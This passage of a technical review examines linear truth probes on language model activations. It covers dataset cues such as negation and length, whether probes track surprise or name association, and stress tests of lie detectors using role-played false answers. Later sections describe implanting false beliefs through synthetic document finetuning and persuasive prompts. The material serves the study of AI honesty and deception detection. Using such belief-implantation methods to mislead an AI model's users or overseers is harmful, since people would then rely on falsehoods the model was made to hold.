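TruthfulQA's questions cover 38 categories and target errors that a model can pick up from its training text. The false answers are often popular beliefs, so a probe that detected popular belief instead of truth would do badly on many of the questions.

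### Varied negations

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a method between editing and free writing. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for simple true claims of four kinds: definitional, empirical, logical and fictional. They then asked it to make each claim false, using different strategies for variety. These are some of the results:

| Strategy | True claim | False claim |
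|---|---|---|
| Add "not" or "no" | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Change a quantity | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Substitute wrong information | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |

In the prompt, Ying and colleagues also suggested replacing key terms with their opposites. They removed poor or ambiguous claims by hand, leaving about 600 true and 600 false claims of each kind. For a fifth kind, ethical truth, they adapted an existing dataset.

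Each false claim still has a true original, so the topic cancels out of the average difference between them. Because the edits vary, no single kind of edit dominates that difference. But negation still makes the false claims easier to spot. If a quarter of the false claims contained "not" and none of the true ones did, labelling claims with "not" false and all others true would be right 62.5% of the time.

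Ying and colleagues argue that their data have no trivial cue, because true and false claims mix when plotted along the directions in which the activations vary most. This rules out a cue that dominates the activations, but a probe can also use directions in which they vary much less, and one of those could contain a consistent trace of the word "not".

### Turning a model's answers into statements

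Servedio and colleagues wanted false statements that a model would really produce, so they took them from its answers to TriviaQA questions, which come from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Their procedure works like this:

1. Show Llama 2-7B ten example questions with full-sentence answers, such as "Bruce Willis' real first name is Walter", and then a new question.
2. Sample ten answers. Remove duplicates and answers shorter than five tokens.
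3. Ask GPT-4o mini to compare each answer with the answer key and label it correct or incorrect.
4. Calculate the share of correct answers, $p$, and keep the question only if $|p-0.5|<0.1$.
5. Use the answers to the remaining questions as true and false statements.

If all ten answers remain after step 2, the condition as written requires exactly five to be correct. If only seven remain, three or four can be correct. One set of seven includes the true statement "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and the false statement "Sir Lancelot was married to Queen Guinevere."

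This gives several true and false statements about the same fact, so topics are well balanced between true and false even though the statements don't form exact minimal pairs. As with the perplexity-guided near misses, each model has its own dataset.

Servedio and colleagues trained Azaria and Mitchell's probe on 13 of the quiz sources and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each source. Its average accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7B was 0.594, the best of the five layers they tried. Scores for individual sources ranged from 0.538 to 0.654, and adjusting the threshold didn't help.

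The probe did even worse on statements made in the same way from two other question collections. Its accuracy was 0.49 to 0.52 on TruthfulQA and 0.49 to 0.56 on SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about Wikipedia passages.

### Why did the probe do so badly?

One possible reason is that Llama 2-7B produced the errors itself, so they are realistic and the probe can't succeed by detecting absurd sentences. However, the near misses that Servedio and colleagues made from tables were also plausible to the model, and a probe trained on them reached 0.77.

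An earlier test also suggests that a model's own errors aren't always so hard to detect. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7B continue from true statements. Three people checked the resulting sentences, and 245 were usable. When Servedio and colleagues repeated this test, the probe's AUROC at the last layer was 0.77. Its accuracy was 0.64 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.73 with a threshold chosen on held-out data.

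Weak knowledge is a second possible reason. The procedure keeps questions that the model gets right about half the time. Servedio and colleagues take this mix of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model knows the fact but tends to hallucinate. But a question would also pass the filter if the model gave about equal probability to two answers, one of them right. In that case, the model's activations might contain no information about which answer is right.

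A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the probe is right 83% of the time about facts the model knows, as on the True-False dataset, and 50% of the time about the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 59.4% if the model knew only about 28% of the facts.

The labels could also be wrong. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a probe with a real accuracy of $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of

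$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e.$$

With $a=0.83$, about 36% of the labels would have to be wrong to lower the score to 0.594. If 10% were wrong, the score would still be 0.76. Errors in the training labels could lower it further, but label noise is unlikely to be the main explanation, because GPT-4o mini had an answer key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that even small recent models agree closely with human graders when they compare answers with a reference.

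This dataset is probably noisier than usual, because the filter favours questions on which the judge is inconsistent. If the model gives the same answer in ten wordings and the judge accepts five, the question passes the filter with half its labels wrong. The answer key has errors too. One of the example answers that Servedio and colleagues wrote from it says that Norway was the first European country to abolish capital punishment, but San Marino did so in 1865, 40 years earlier.

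Varied wording may also have made the task harder. The probe gave the true statement "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a score of 0.79, but gave the false version with cow's milk 0.85. It gave another true version, "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'", 0.49. These are a few examples, but they suggest that rewording a statement can change its score more than making it false does.

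Weak knowledge seems the most important of these explanations, since the filter selects for it directly. To test this, researchers could keep the questions and replace the wrong answers with random ones. If the probe still did badly, the realism of the errors couldn't be the main cause. Researchers could also test the probe on questions that the model answers correctly nine times out of ten.

### When the wording reveals the label

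The fact-checking dataset FEVER is a well-studied example of claims whose style reveals the label. It pairs claims with evidence that supports them, refutes them or doesn't settle the matter. Its annotators made false claims by rewriting true ones, so their method also falls between editing and free writing.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT to predict FEVER's labels from the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three labels. Negative phrases were a strong cue. In the training data, 83% of uses of "did not" and 90% of uses of "yet to" were in refuted claims. A similar classifier reached 79% accuracy in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), which left out the claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

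BERT's training data included Wikipedia, so BERT might have classified some claims using facts from that data. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word vectors that contain some information about the world and 54.1% with random vectors. Most of the simpler classifier's advantage over guessing therefore came from patterns in the claims.

Careful data collection can avoid most of this. In the later fact-checking dataset *FEVEROUS* (2021), a classifier that saw only the claims scored 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label.

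TruthfulQA has had similar problems. In its original multiple-choice version, several wrong answers were often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was likely to be correct. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which offers one true and one false answer, matched in format and length where possible.

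Some cues remained in the new version. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), 25% of its true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. This makes sense for a dataset about misconceptions, where a true answer often begins by denying one. A rule that labels an answer true if it opens with a negation, and false otherwise, would be right about 60% of the time.

A logistic regression with six features scored 68.9% on this version without seeing the questions. The features are whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long its tokens are on average, and how varied its vocabulary is. The same features worked much better on HaluEval QA, where they reached an AUROC of 0.973, mainly because the correct and hallucinated answers in that dataset differ in length.

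Chandak and colleagues got 83% on the new TruthfulQA by fine-tuning a language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the answer pairs and testing it on the other half, again without the questions. Many of the answers are full sentences, and the model may have learned which ones are true before fine-tuning, so the score can't be attributed to wording alone.

Evans and colleagues compared models' scores on the two versions of TruthfulQA and concluded that the models weren't exploiting the old cues much. That is evidence about models answering questions, but a probe trains on the labels and can learn any cue that predicts them. A cue it learns from one dataset might also be wrong for another, because negation suggests a false claim in FEVER and a true answer in TruthfulQA.

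Casper and colleagues trained a text classifier on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, and it was right about three-quarters of the time on held-out claims. They then used reinforcement learning to find prompts that made GPT-3 produce text the classifier would label false. The classifier labelled 95% of the resulting text false, but much of it was toxic or described violence and made no true or false claim.

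Having a language model write the falsehoods may strengthen the cues. On MMLU, where the options come from human exams, Chandak and colleagues' method scored 39% without the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which adds wrong options from GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing.

### How to reduce the cues

The simplest precaution is to train a text-only classifier on the same data split as the probe and report both scores. If a classifier using six features of the wording reaches 69% accuracy, a probe's 75% is weak evidence that the activations represent truth. The baseline should include a simple classifier like this one, because a large pretrained model may succeed by knowing the facts.

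Writers can also match the length and style of the true and false claims from the start, by using the same range of lengths, the same amount of hedging and the same share of negations in each half. A true claim can include a negation, as in "Marie Curie did not discover penicillin." The revised TruthfulQA shows why writers still need to measure the result.

If cues remain, removing some of the pairs can reduce them. *Judging by the Cover* describes a method that repeatedly removes the pairs that contribute most to the six-feature classifier's success, retraining the classifier each time. On TruthfulQA, the method kept 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528.

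*Judging by the Cover* also tested classifiers on new answers with the usual cues reversed, so that the false answers had the negative openings, hedging and extra length. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of only 0.27 after training on the full dataset, which suggests it had relied on the cues. After training on the cleaned version, its accuracy rose to 0.45, which is still below chance.

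Schuster and colleagues kept all their training data but gave more weight to examples that break the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6% on a test set designed so that the claim alone couldn't reveal the label.

Pairing each false claim with a true one by the same writer controls for both topic and style. After "Marie Curie discovered penicillin", the writer could add "Marie Curie studied physics in Paris", following the same instructions about length and tone. The two claims share a subject and an author but are not a minimal pair. If the false claim is a misconception, such as "Camels store water in their humps", the writer can add the correction, "Camels store fat in their humps", which is a closer match. Both claims in a pair should go in the same split, either training or test, because otherwise training on one could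 help the probe classify the other.

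## Is the probe reading truth, or how surprising the statement is?

Replacing the true object in a statement, for example "Warsaw" with "Montevideo", usually makes the text less probable as well as false. A probe could therefore do well by detecting improbable text, without any information about truth.

Surprise is a plausible explanation because language models learn by predicting the next token, so their activations probably contain information about how well the text matched the prediction. The near misses that Servedio and colleagues made count against the simplest version of this explanation. The false sentences often had lower perplexity than the true ones, and a probe still did well on them. But a sentence can have low perplexity even when it contains a long name whose first token is surprising, so the near misses don't quite rule out surprise.

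### How closely does truth follow probability?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that only examples on which two explanations make different predictions can show which one fits a probe. Truth and probability agree on most plain statements but often disagree on negated ones. Given "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 rates "France" the most probable country, although that ending makes the sentence false.

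Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation $r$ between a statement's truth value and the log probability this model assigns to the statement. The other columns of the table illustrate what those correlations would mean for a rule that uses only probability.

| Dataset | Correlation $r$ | Gap $d$ | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cities* | 0.85 | 3.23 | 95% |
| *sp_en_trans* | 0.95 | 6.08 | 99.9% |
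| *neg_cities* | −0.63 | −1.62 | 21% |
| *neg_sp_en_trans* | −0.89 | −3.90 | 3% |

If half of the statements are true, the conversion is

$$d=\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the average log probabilities of the true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation within each class. Suppose also that the log probabilities in each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance. A rule that labels a statement true when its log probability is above the midpoint is then right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *cities*, $d$ is $1.70/0.527\approx3.23$, and $\Phi(1.61)\approx0.95$.

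Real log probabilities won't follow these assumptions exactly. They also depend on the city's name, since a rare name lowers the probability of both statements about it. Comparing the two statements about the same city would remove that influence and might do better than 95%.

A high score on *cities* is therefore weak evidence of what a probe has learned. A score on *neg_cities* is stronger evidence, because a probe that had learned only probability would rank most of those statements backwards. A backwards ranking wouldn't prove that the probe had learned probability, though, because the strength of the link between two names also predicts the wrong label for a negated statement.

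The correlation also appears in text that isn't made from templates. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions truthfully as a normal assistant and falsely in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The true answer had the higher log-likelihood in 83% of the pairs, averaged over 15 characters, even though the model had written both answers.

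### Training a probe on probability alone

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called *likely* to test how well a probe that detects only plausibility would classify statements as true or false. They used LLaMA-13B to generate 10,000 random texts of up to 100 tokens, where the final token was either the most likely one or the 100th most likely. Most of the texts break off mid-sentence, so they have no truth value. One "likely" text advertises a market study of knitwear and ends with "covers the latent demand outlook for". One "unlikely" text is a programming question that ends with "I have installed python 3.7 together".

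Probes trained on *likely* classified truth poorly on average. They were accurate on some datasets, including *sp_en_trans*, where true statements are nearly always more probable than false ones. On others, especially those where true statements tend to be less probable, they did worse than chance. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent information about truth that goes beyond plausibility.

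The below-chance scores show that the probe had learned something that carries over to factual statements. A probe that had learned only quirks of the random texts would have scored close to 50% on the negated datasets. The actual probe's errors are what we would expect if it were detecting how surprising a statement is.

However, *likely* covers only one kind of surprise, because its unexpected token is always the last one. In "The city of Baghdad is in China." the unexpected word comes before the full stop, where the probe usually reads the activation. A model could represent "this token was unexpected" and "something earlier in this sentence was unexpected" in different directions. A probe trained on *likely* would learn the first direction, so a probe trained on *cities* might still use the second.

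Walker, Humayun and colleagues used the dataset again in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026). They tested difference-in-means probes from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B on Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets. One version of the probes used ordinary activations, and the other used "centroids", which describe how a part of the network responds to small changes in its input. To compute a centroid, they added up that part's outputs and took the gradient of the sum with respect to its inputs.

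The centroid probes transferred better from *likely* to the truth datasets. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that *likely* identifies plausibility, and they take the better transfer as a sign that centroids capture the action of producing a truthful statement. But a probe that detects plausibility should also transfer well wherever true statements are more plausible. Better transfer to negated statements would be more convincing, because a better plausibility detector should score lower on them.

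### A plausibility direction that changes the model's answers

Another of Marks and Tegmark's results fits less well with a clean separation between truth and probability. They tested whether moving activations along a probe's direction changes whether the model labels a statement TRUE or FALSE. The prompt contained two claims about Spanish words, each followed by its label, and then a third claim for the model to label.

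For false claims, they added the probe's direction to the activations near the end of the claim. For true claims, they subtracted it. They then compared $D=P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$ before and after. The effect on false claims is

$$\frac{D_{\text{shifted}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means that the shift changed nothing, and 1 means that the model called false claims true as confidently as it did real true ones. If, to use invented numbers, $D$ averaged −0.8 for false claims and 0.8 for true ones, an effect of 0.70 would raise the false claims to 0.32. These are the effects for difference-in-means directions:

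| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cities* | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| *cities* and *neg_cities* | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| *larger_than* | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| *larger_than* and *smaller_than* | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| *likely* | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction from *likely* had a substantial effect in both models, although its training texts contain no true or false statements. Marks and Tegmark call it a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth directions. It was weaker in 11 of the 16 comparisons in the table. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was more effective than the direction from *cities* at making the model treat false claims as true.

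One possible reason is that the claims came from *sp_en_trans*, the dataset with the 0.95 correlation, where a model could give mostly correct verdicts by relying on plausibility. If the effect depends on that correlation, it should shrink on *neg_sp_en_trans*.

The size of the shift may also matter. Each direction is as long as the gap between the two class averages in its own training data. If likely and unlikely texts are far apart, the shift is large, and even a small overlap with a truth direction could change the verdict. Fitting the direction by logistic regression gave effects of only 0.05 and 0.08 in the 13-billion-parameter model, so the result depends heavily on the extraction method. Marks and Tegmark list the result among the questions they could not answer.

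### Making the false answer more likely

Another way to separate the two explanations is to change the context until the model predicts a false answer. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with a simulated game. In each round, the user asks a simple question, such as whether 9 is a prime number, and the assistant earns a point only for a wrong answer. After a series of mostly wrong answers, the model predicts another one.

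The researchers then gave the final question either a true or a false answer and applied existing probes to both. The false answer was more likely in all 100 pairs. Its average log-likelihood was −0.001 (a probability of about 99.9%), compared with −4.383 (about 1.2%) for the true answer. A probe that treated probable text as true would have an AUROC near 0.

| What the probe's training data contained | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
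|---|---|---|---|
| *cities* and *sp_en_trans* with their negations | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.592 |
| The same statements as replies in a chat | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.526 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 0.870 | 0.302 |

The first row is strong evidence that the probe isn't reading surprise in two of the models. The score on Gemma 4 was 0.592, which is close to chance. But the same statements in chat format gave 0.999, so the change from plain sentences to a conversation may explain the failure better than surprise does. The last two probes were trained only on true sentences, where only the instruction distinguished the classes, and they did much worse overall.

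However, a probe could succeed at this game by detecting a contradiction within the text, even if the model had never learned what a prime number is. In the published example, each question comes with a line headed "Factual assessment" that gives the correct answer. The true reply repeats that line, and the false reply contradicts it.

In another test by von Klinski and colleagues, the system prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but the true answer, "(13)", disobeyed this instruction and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. The probe from the first row of the table scored 0.070 on Llama and 0.050 on Gemma 3, so it ranked the false answer above the true one in almost every pair. They attribute this to a correlation between truth and compliance in the activations. Wrong brackets are presumably also unexpected after such an instruction, so the low scores may partly reflect how surprising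 the answer's format was.

They largely prevented these failures by changing the training data. They started with statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. They included both answers to each question and labelled them by their truth, even though the model assigned more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability to the false one. A probe trained on this mixture scored at least 0.988 on both tests for all three models.

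### Why truth and surprise are hard to separate

A model may have to compute something like surprise to represent truth at all. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show how this could happen in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained very small transformers on sequences of two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute. For example, a sequence might pair France's capital with Paris, then Churchill's nationality with British. Every subject has one correct attribute. In a share $\rho$ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random.

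Recognising an error in the first fact helps the network predict the second, because it then knows not to expect the correct attribute. With very many possible attributes, this saves $H_2(\rho)$ bits per sequence, where

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The saving is one bit if half of the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Real text may offer a similar benefit. In a collection of news articles with events labeled as having happened or not, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions in the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

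The simplest version of the network detects an error by cancellation. The subject $x$ adds a vector for its correct attribute, with weight $\beta_1$, and subtracts a vector for itself, with weight $\alpha_1$. The attribute does the reverse. It adds a vector for the subject it belongs to, with weight $\alpha_2$, and subtracts a vector for itself, with weight $\beta_2$. If the two match, the vectors partly cancel, and the squared length of the sum is

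$$(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)^2+(\beta_1-\beta_2)^2.$$

If they don't match, nothing cancels, and the squared length is $\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2+\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2$. When all four weights equal 1, the squared length is 0 for a true fact and 4 for a false one. A later step rescales the whole activation to a fixed length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect.

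A probe on this network would detect a mismatch between the attribute the network had learned to predict and the one in the text. That is very close to surprise, and in this artificial world the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. But the mismatch is narrower than perplexity, since rare words, typos and unusual grammar raise perplexity without contradicting any stored fact.

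Haller and colleagues introduced typing errors and unusual word order that made both true and false statements more surprising. A probe couldn't use this added surprise to tell them apart, and probe scores fell as the average perplexity rose. The scores fell even on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly. One explanation is that unfamiliar wording makes it harder for the model to retrieve the fact it needs to compare with the statement.

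### Random errors and consistent errors

If models learn what to expect from their training text, a false statement is surprising only when the text doesn't predict it. To study this, Krestnikov trained small transformers on mathematical problems in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the training data, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

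Krestnikov then calculated how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one that the error generator could produce:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct solution beats one random error | Correct share, one false rule |
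|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over the consistent false rule. The 48.8% share doesn't show that it preferred the false rule either, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which makes them more probable. The share was 49.3% for problems where the lengths matched. The smaller models had low shares with random errors partly because they assigned some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training.

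The third column matters for truth-probing datasets because they also compare a truth with one particular falsehood. Suppose a model assigns half of the probability to the correct answer and divides the other half evenly among ten wrong answers. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any one wrong answer, even though the model has no overall preference for the truth. Krestnikov's data had an average of 12 possible wrong solutions per problem. Birthplaces are probably similar, because mistakes can name many cities. A popular misconception concentrates the probability on one wrong answer, which makes that falsehood much less surprising.

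Why the 86-million-parameter model favoured correct solutions is less clear. A consistent rule should be easier to learn than random errors, because its answers can be predicted from the problem. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave some support for this. When a pattern they could learn determined which wrong answer appeared, the correct share fell from 55% to 43%. But two experiments designed to show that models prefer whichever answers they can compress best didn't show it, and models still favoured the truth over one consistent rule of a different kind. Krestnikov measured only the probabilities that the models assigned to solutions, which are a measure of behaviour, so the study doesn't show what a truth probe would detect.

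### Probes on false facts implanted by training

Further training can make a large model assign high probability to a chosen falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web texts. The documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They used this method, called synthetic document finetuning, to teach each model one of 24 false claims. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, to absurd ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

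Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge statements unrelated to the implanted fact. They gave it two answers to a question about that fact, one true and one matching the false claim. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false. The probe did so in most cases, but not for the most absurd claims.

The probe therefore wasn't detecting whether statements matched the real world, since the extra training hadn't changed the facts. It could have been detecting what the model now treated as true, or what it assigned a high probability, since training on 40,000 documents presumably made the false answer more probable and the true one less so. The training changed both in the same direction, so the experiment can't show which one the probe detected.

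Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant the facts with a persuasive system prompt and no extra training. The probe's labels often reversed here too. Yet the prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while the models trained on documents usually defended it. If a belief has to survive such a challenge, the probe was detecting something weaker than belief in the prompted models, such as what the current context makes likely.

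Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the model and included in the test 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe still detected most of the false facts. It missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

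This result may mean that the model still retained some sign that the claims were false after training had made them familiar, but the training documents could also have introduced surprise. They contained more words expressing surprise or unexpectedness than normal web text did, and one component of the probe responded to how normal a text seemed. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference in wording. Including true implanted facts should have prevented the probe from relying only on signs of synthetic text, but not from using a quirk that was stronger in documents about false facts.

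In a later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for signs of falsehood without training a probe. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make more likely, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while a version of Qwen3-8B answered questions related to a false claim.

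In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false claim than when it didn't. In a model trained on documents about a claim, they were nearly absent for that claim but still appeared for other false claims. When a model didn't go along with the falsehood, Sutradhar and Roger used answers written by another model that did, so a lack of false answers can't explain the contrast.

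In Sutradhar and Roger's original model, a prompted falsehood still registered as false, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompts often reversed a truth probe's output. The prompts may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues chose the most convincing of 20 prompts for each claim, while Sutradhar and Roger placed the claim between plain tags. The two studies also used different models and measurement methods.

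Related statements can help show whether an implant changed more than the probability of the trained wording. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, gives the example of training a model on the claim that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025. If the training changed more than the wording, the model's confidence that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026 should also rise, but its confidence in unrelated statements should not. The post tracked these changes with a difference-in-means probe. A 3-billion-parameter model shifted in the expected direction on related statements but also shifted on unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model was more stable on unrelated statements but didn't always update on related ones.

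A cleaner experiment would make a false sentence familiar without making the model accept it. Researchers could train one model on documents that assert a false claim and another on documents that repeat the same sentence but explain that it is a myth. They would need to check that the sentence on its own had become equally probable in both models. A probe that detects surprise should then give it the same score in both, while a probe that detects what the model accepts as true should score it lower in the model trained on the explanations.

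## Is the probe reading truth, or whether two names belong together?

A language model associates the names Paris and France whatever a sentence says about them. A probe that detected only this association would score the false statement "Paris is not in France" as highly as the true statement "Paris is in France".

How surprising a sentence is also depends on the wording around the names. The word "not" is unexpected after "The city of Paris is", so the negated sentence is presumably less probable than the plain one. A misspelt verb would also make a sentence more surprising without weakening the link between its names. The table shows whether each cue would rank a true statement above a false one.

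| True statement | False statement | Ranking by low surprise | Ranking by association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Paris is in Australia. | right | right |
| Paris is in France. | Paris is not in France. | probably right | tie |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Paris is not in France. | wrong | wrong |
| Marie Curie earned her doctorate in Paris. | Marie Curie was born in Paris. | probably right | tie |

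Evidence that a probe isn't tracking surprise therefore may not rule out that it is tracking association. In von Klinski and colleagues' game, for example, the context made a false answer far more probable than the true one, and some probes still ranked the true answer higher. But those probes could have been using association, because a game in the prompt doesn't change what the model learned to link during training.

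### Why swapping objects doesn't separate the two

In affirmative sentences, truth and association nearly always go together. A model's training text often mentions Baghdad and Iraq together, largely because Baghdad is in Iraq, so the model links the two names. Replacing "Iraq" with "China" in "Baghdad is in Iraq" makes the statement false and joins two names that have little to do with each other. Random substitutions and object swaps both have this effect.

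Balancing the objects doesn't stop a probe from relying on whether two names belong together. Even if "China" ends as many true statements as false ones, it follows Chinese cities in the true ones and other cities in the false ones. More data doesn't prevent this either. Wu and Wei made their 1.15 million statements from affirmative templates such as "{h} speaks the language {t}.", so a probe could in principle do well on all of them by detecting association.

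Near misses help separate truth from association only if the wrong object is also associated with the subject. Kraków is a plausible birthplace for Marie Curie but has little connection with her. Paris, where she lived and worked, would be a better test.

### What happens when "not" is added?

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth but keeps its names the same. Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) used this to test Azaria and Mitchell's probe and contrast-consistent search on LLaMA 30B. Contrast-consistent search needs no true or false labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. They found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, for instance, failed on statements containing "not".

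The kind of failure matters. Association would make a probe rank negated statements backwards, not just at random.

Marks and Tegmark saw signs of such a reversal when they plotted activations for *cities* and *neg_cities* from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In early layers, the true and false statements in the two datasets separated in opposite directions. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association", as between Beijing and China, and that the later layers represent something more abstract.

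A small model of the activations shows how this sequence could arise. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the activation is

$$x=m+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

where $m$ contains everything else, including the effect of the word "not". The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ also separates true from false, but it points the other way for negated statements.

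Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found two directions of this kind in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. They call the second one polarity-sensitive, where polarity means whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. In *cities* and *neg_cities*, the product $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the city is in the named country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". So for these statements, the polarity-sensitive truth direction represents whether the two names belong together.

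The difference of means is $\theta_A=2(t_G+t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $\theta_N=2(t_G-t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the two results is

$$\cos(\theta_A,\theta_N)=\frac{|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2}{|t_G|^2+|t_P|^2}.$$

This is close to −1 when $t_P$ is much longer, 0 when they are equally long, and close to 1 when $t_G$ is much longer. So the directions in Marks and Tegmark's plots could go from opposite to aligned just because the general truth signal grew relative to the association signal.

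### Following the two directions through the layers

Poulis and colleagues measured this change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on *cities* at every layer and tested it on *neg_cities*. The probe was almost perfect on *cities* from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so it nearly always gave false statements higher truth scores than true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

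They also calculated how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each of Bürger and colleagues' directions explains.

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General truth direction | Cosine from the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |

The last column is a rough estimate that treats these shares as squared lengths. It fits the reversed ranking at layer 7. After layer 12, the general direction dominates and the polarity-sensitive one weakens. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two equally strong directions reflect a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property.

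Poulis and colleagues also say that probes on early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. That can't be literally right, because every statement in *cities* is affirmative, so a detector of "not" would give them all the same score. The reversed ranking fits better with probes that capture the association between the two names, or the truth of the sentence without its "not".

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, separated polarity from the other two properties. For each city, they ran four statements through Llama-2-7B, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". Their method finds directions in which the differences between these versions are large compared with the ordinary variation between statements. It doesn't use the true and false labels.

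The strongest direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the city is in the named country, ignoring "not". The third separated affirmative from negated statements. Each of the first three directions thus matched one of the properties. This is more informative than their orthogonality, which Schouten and Bloem emphasise, because the method always returns orthogonal directions.

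### How negated statements improve a probe

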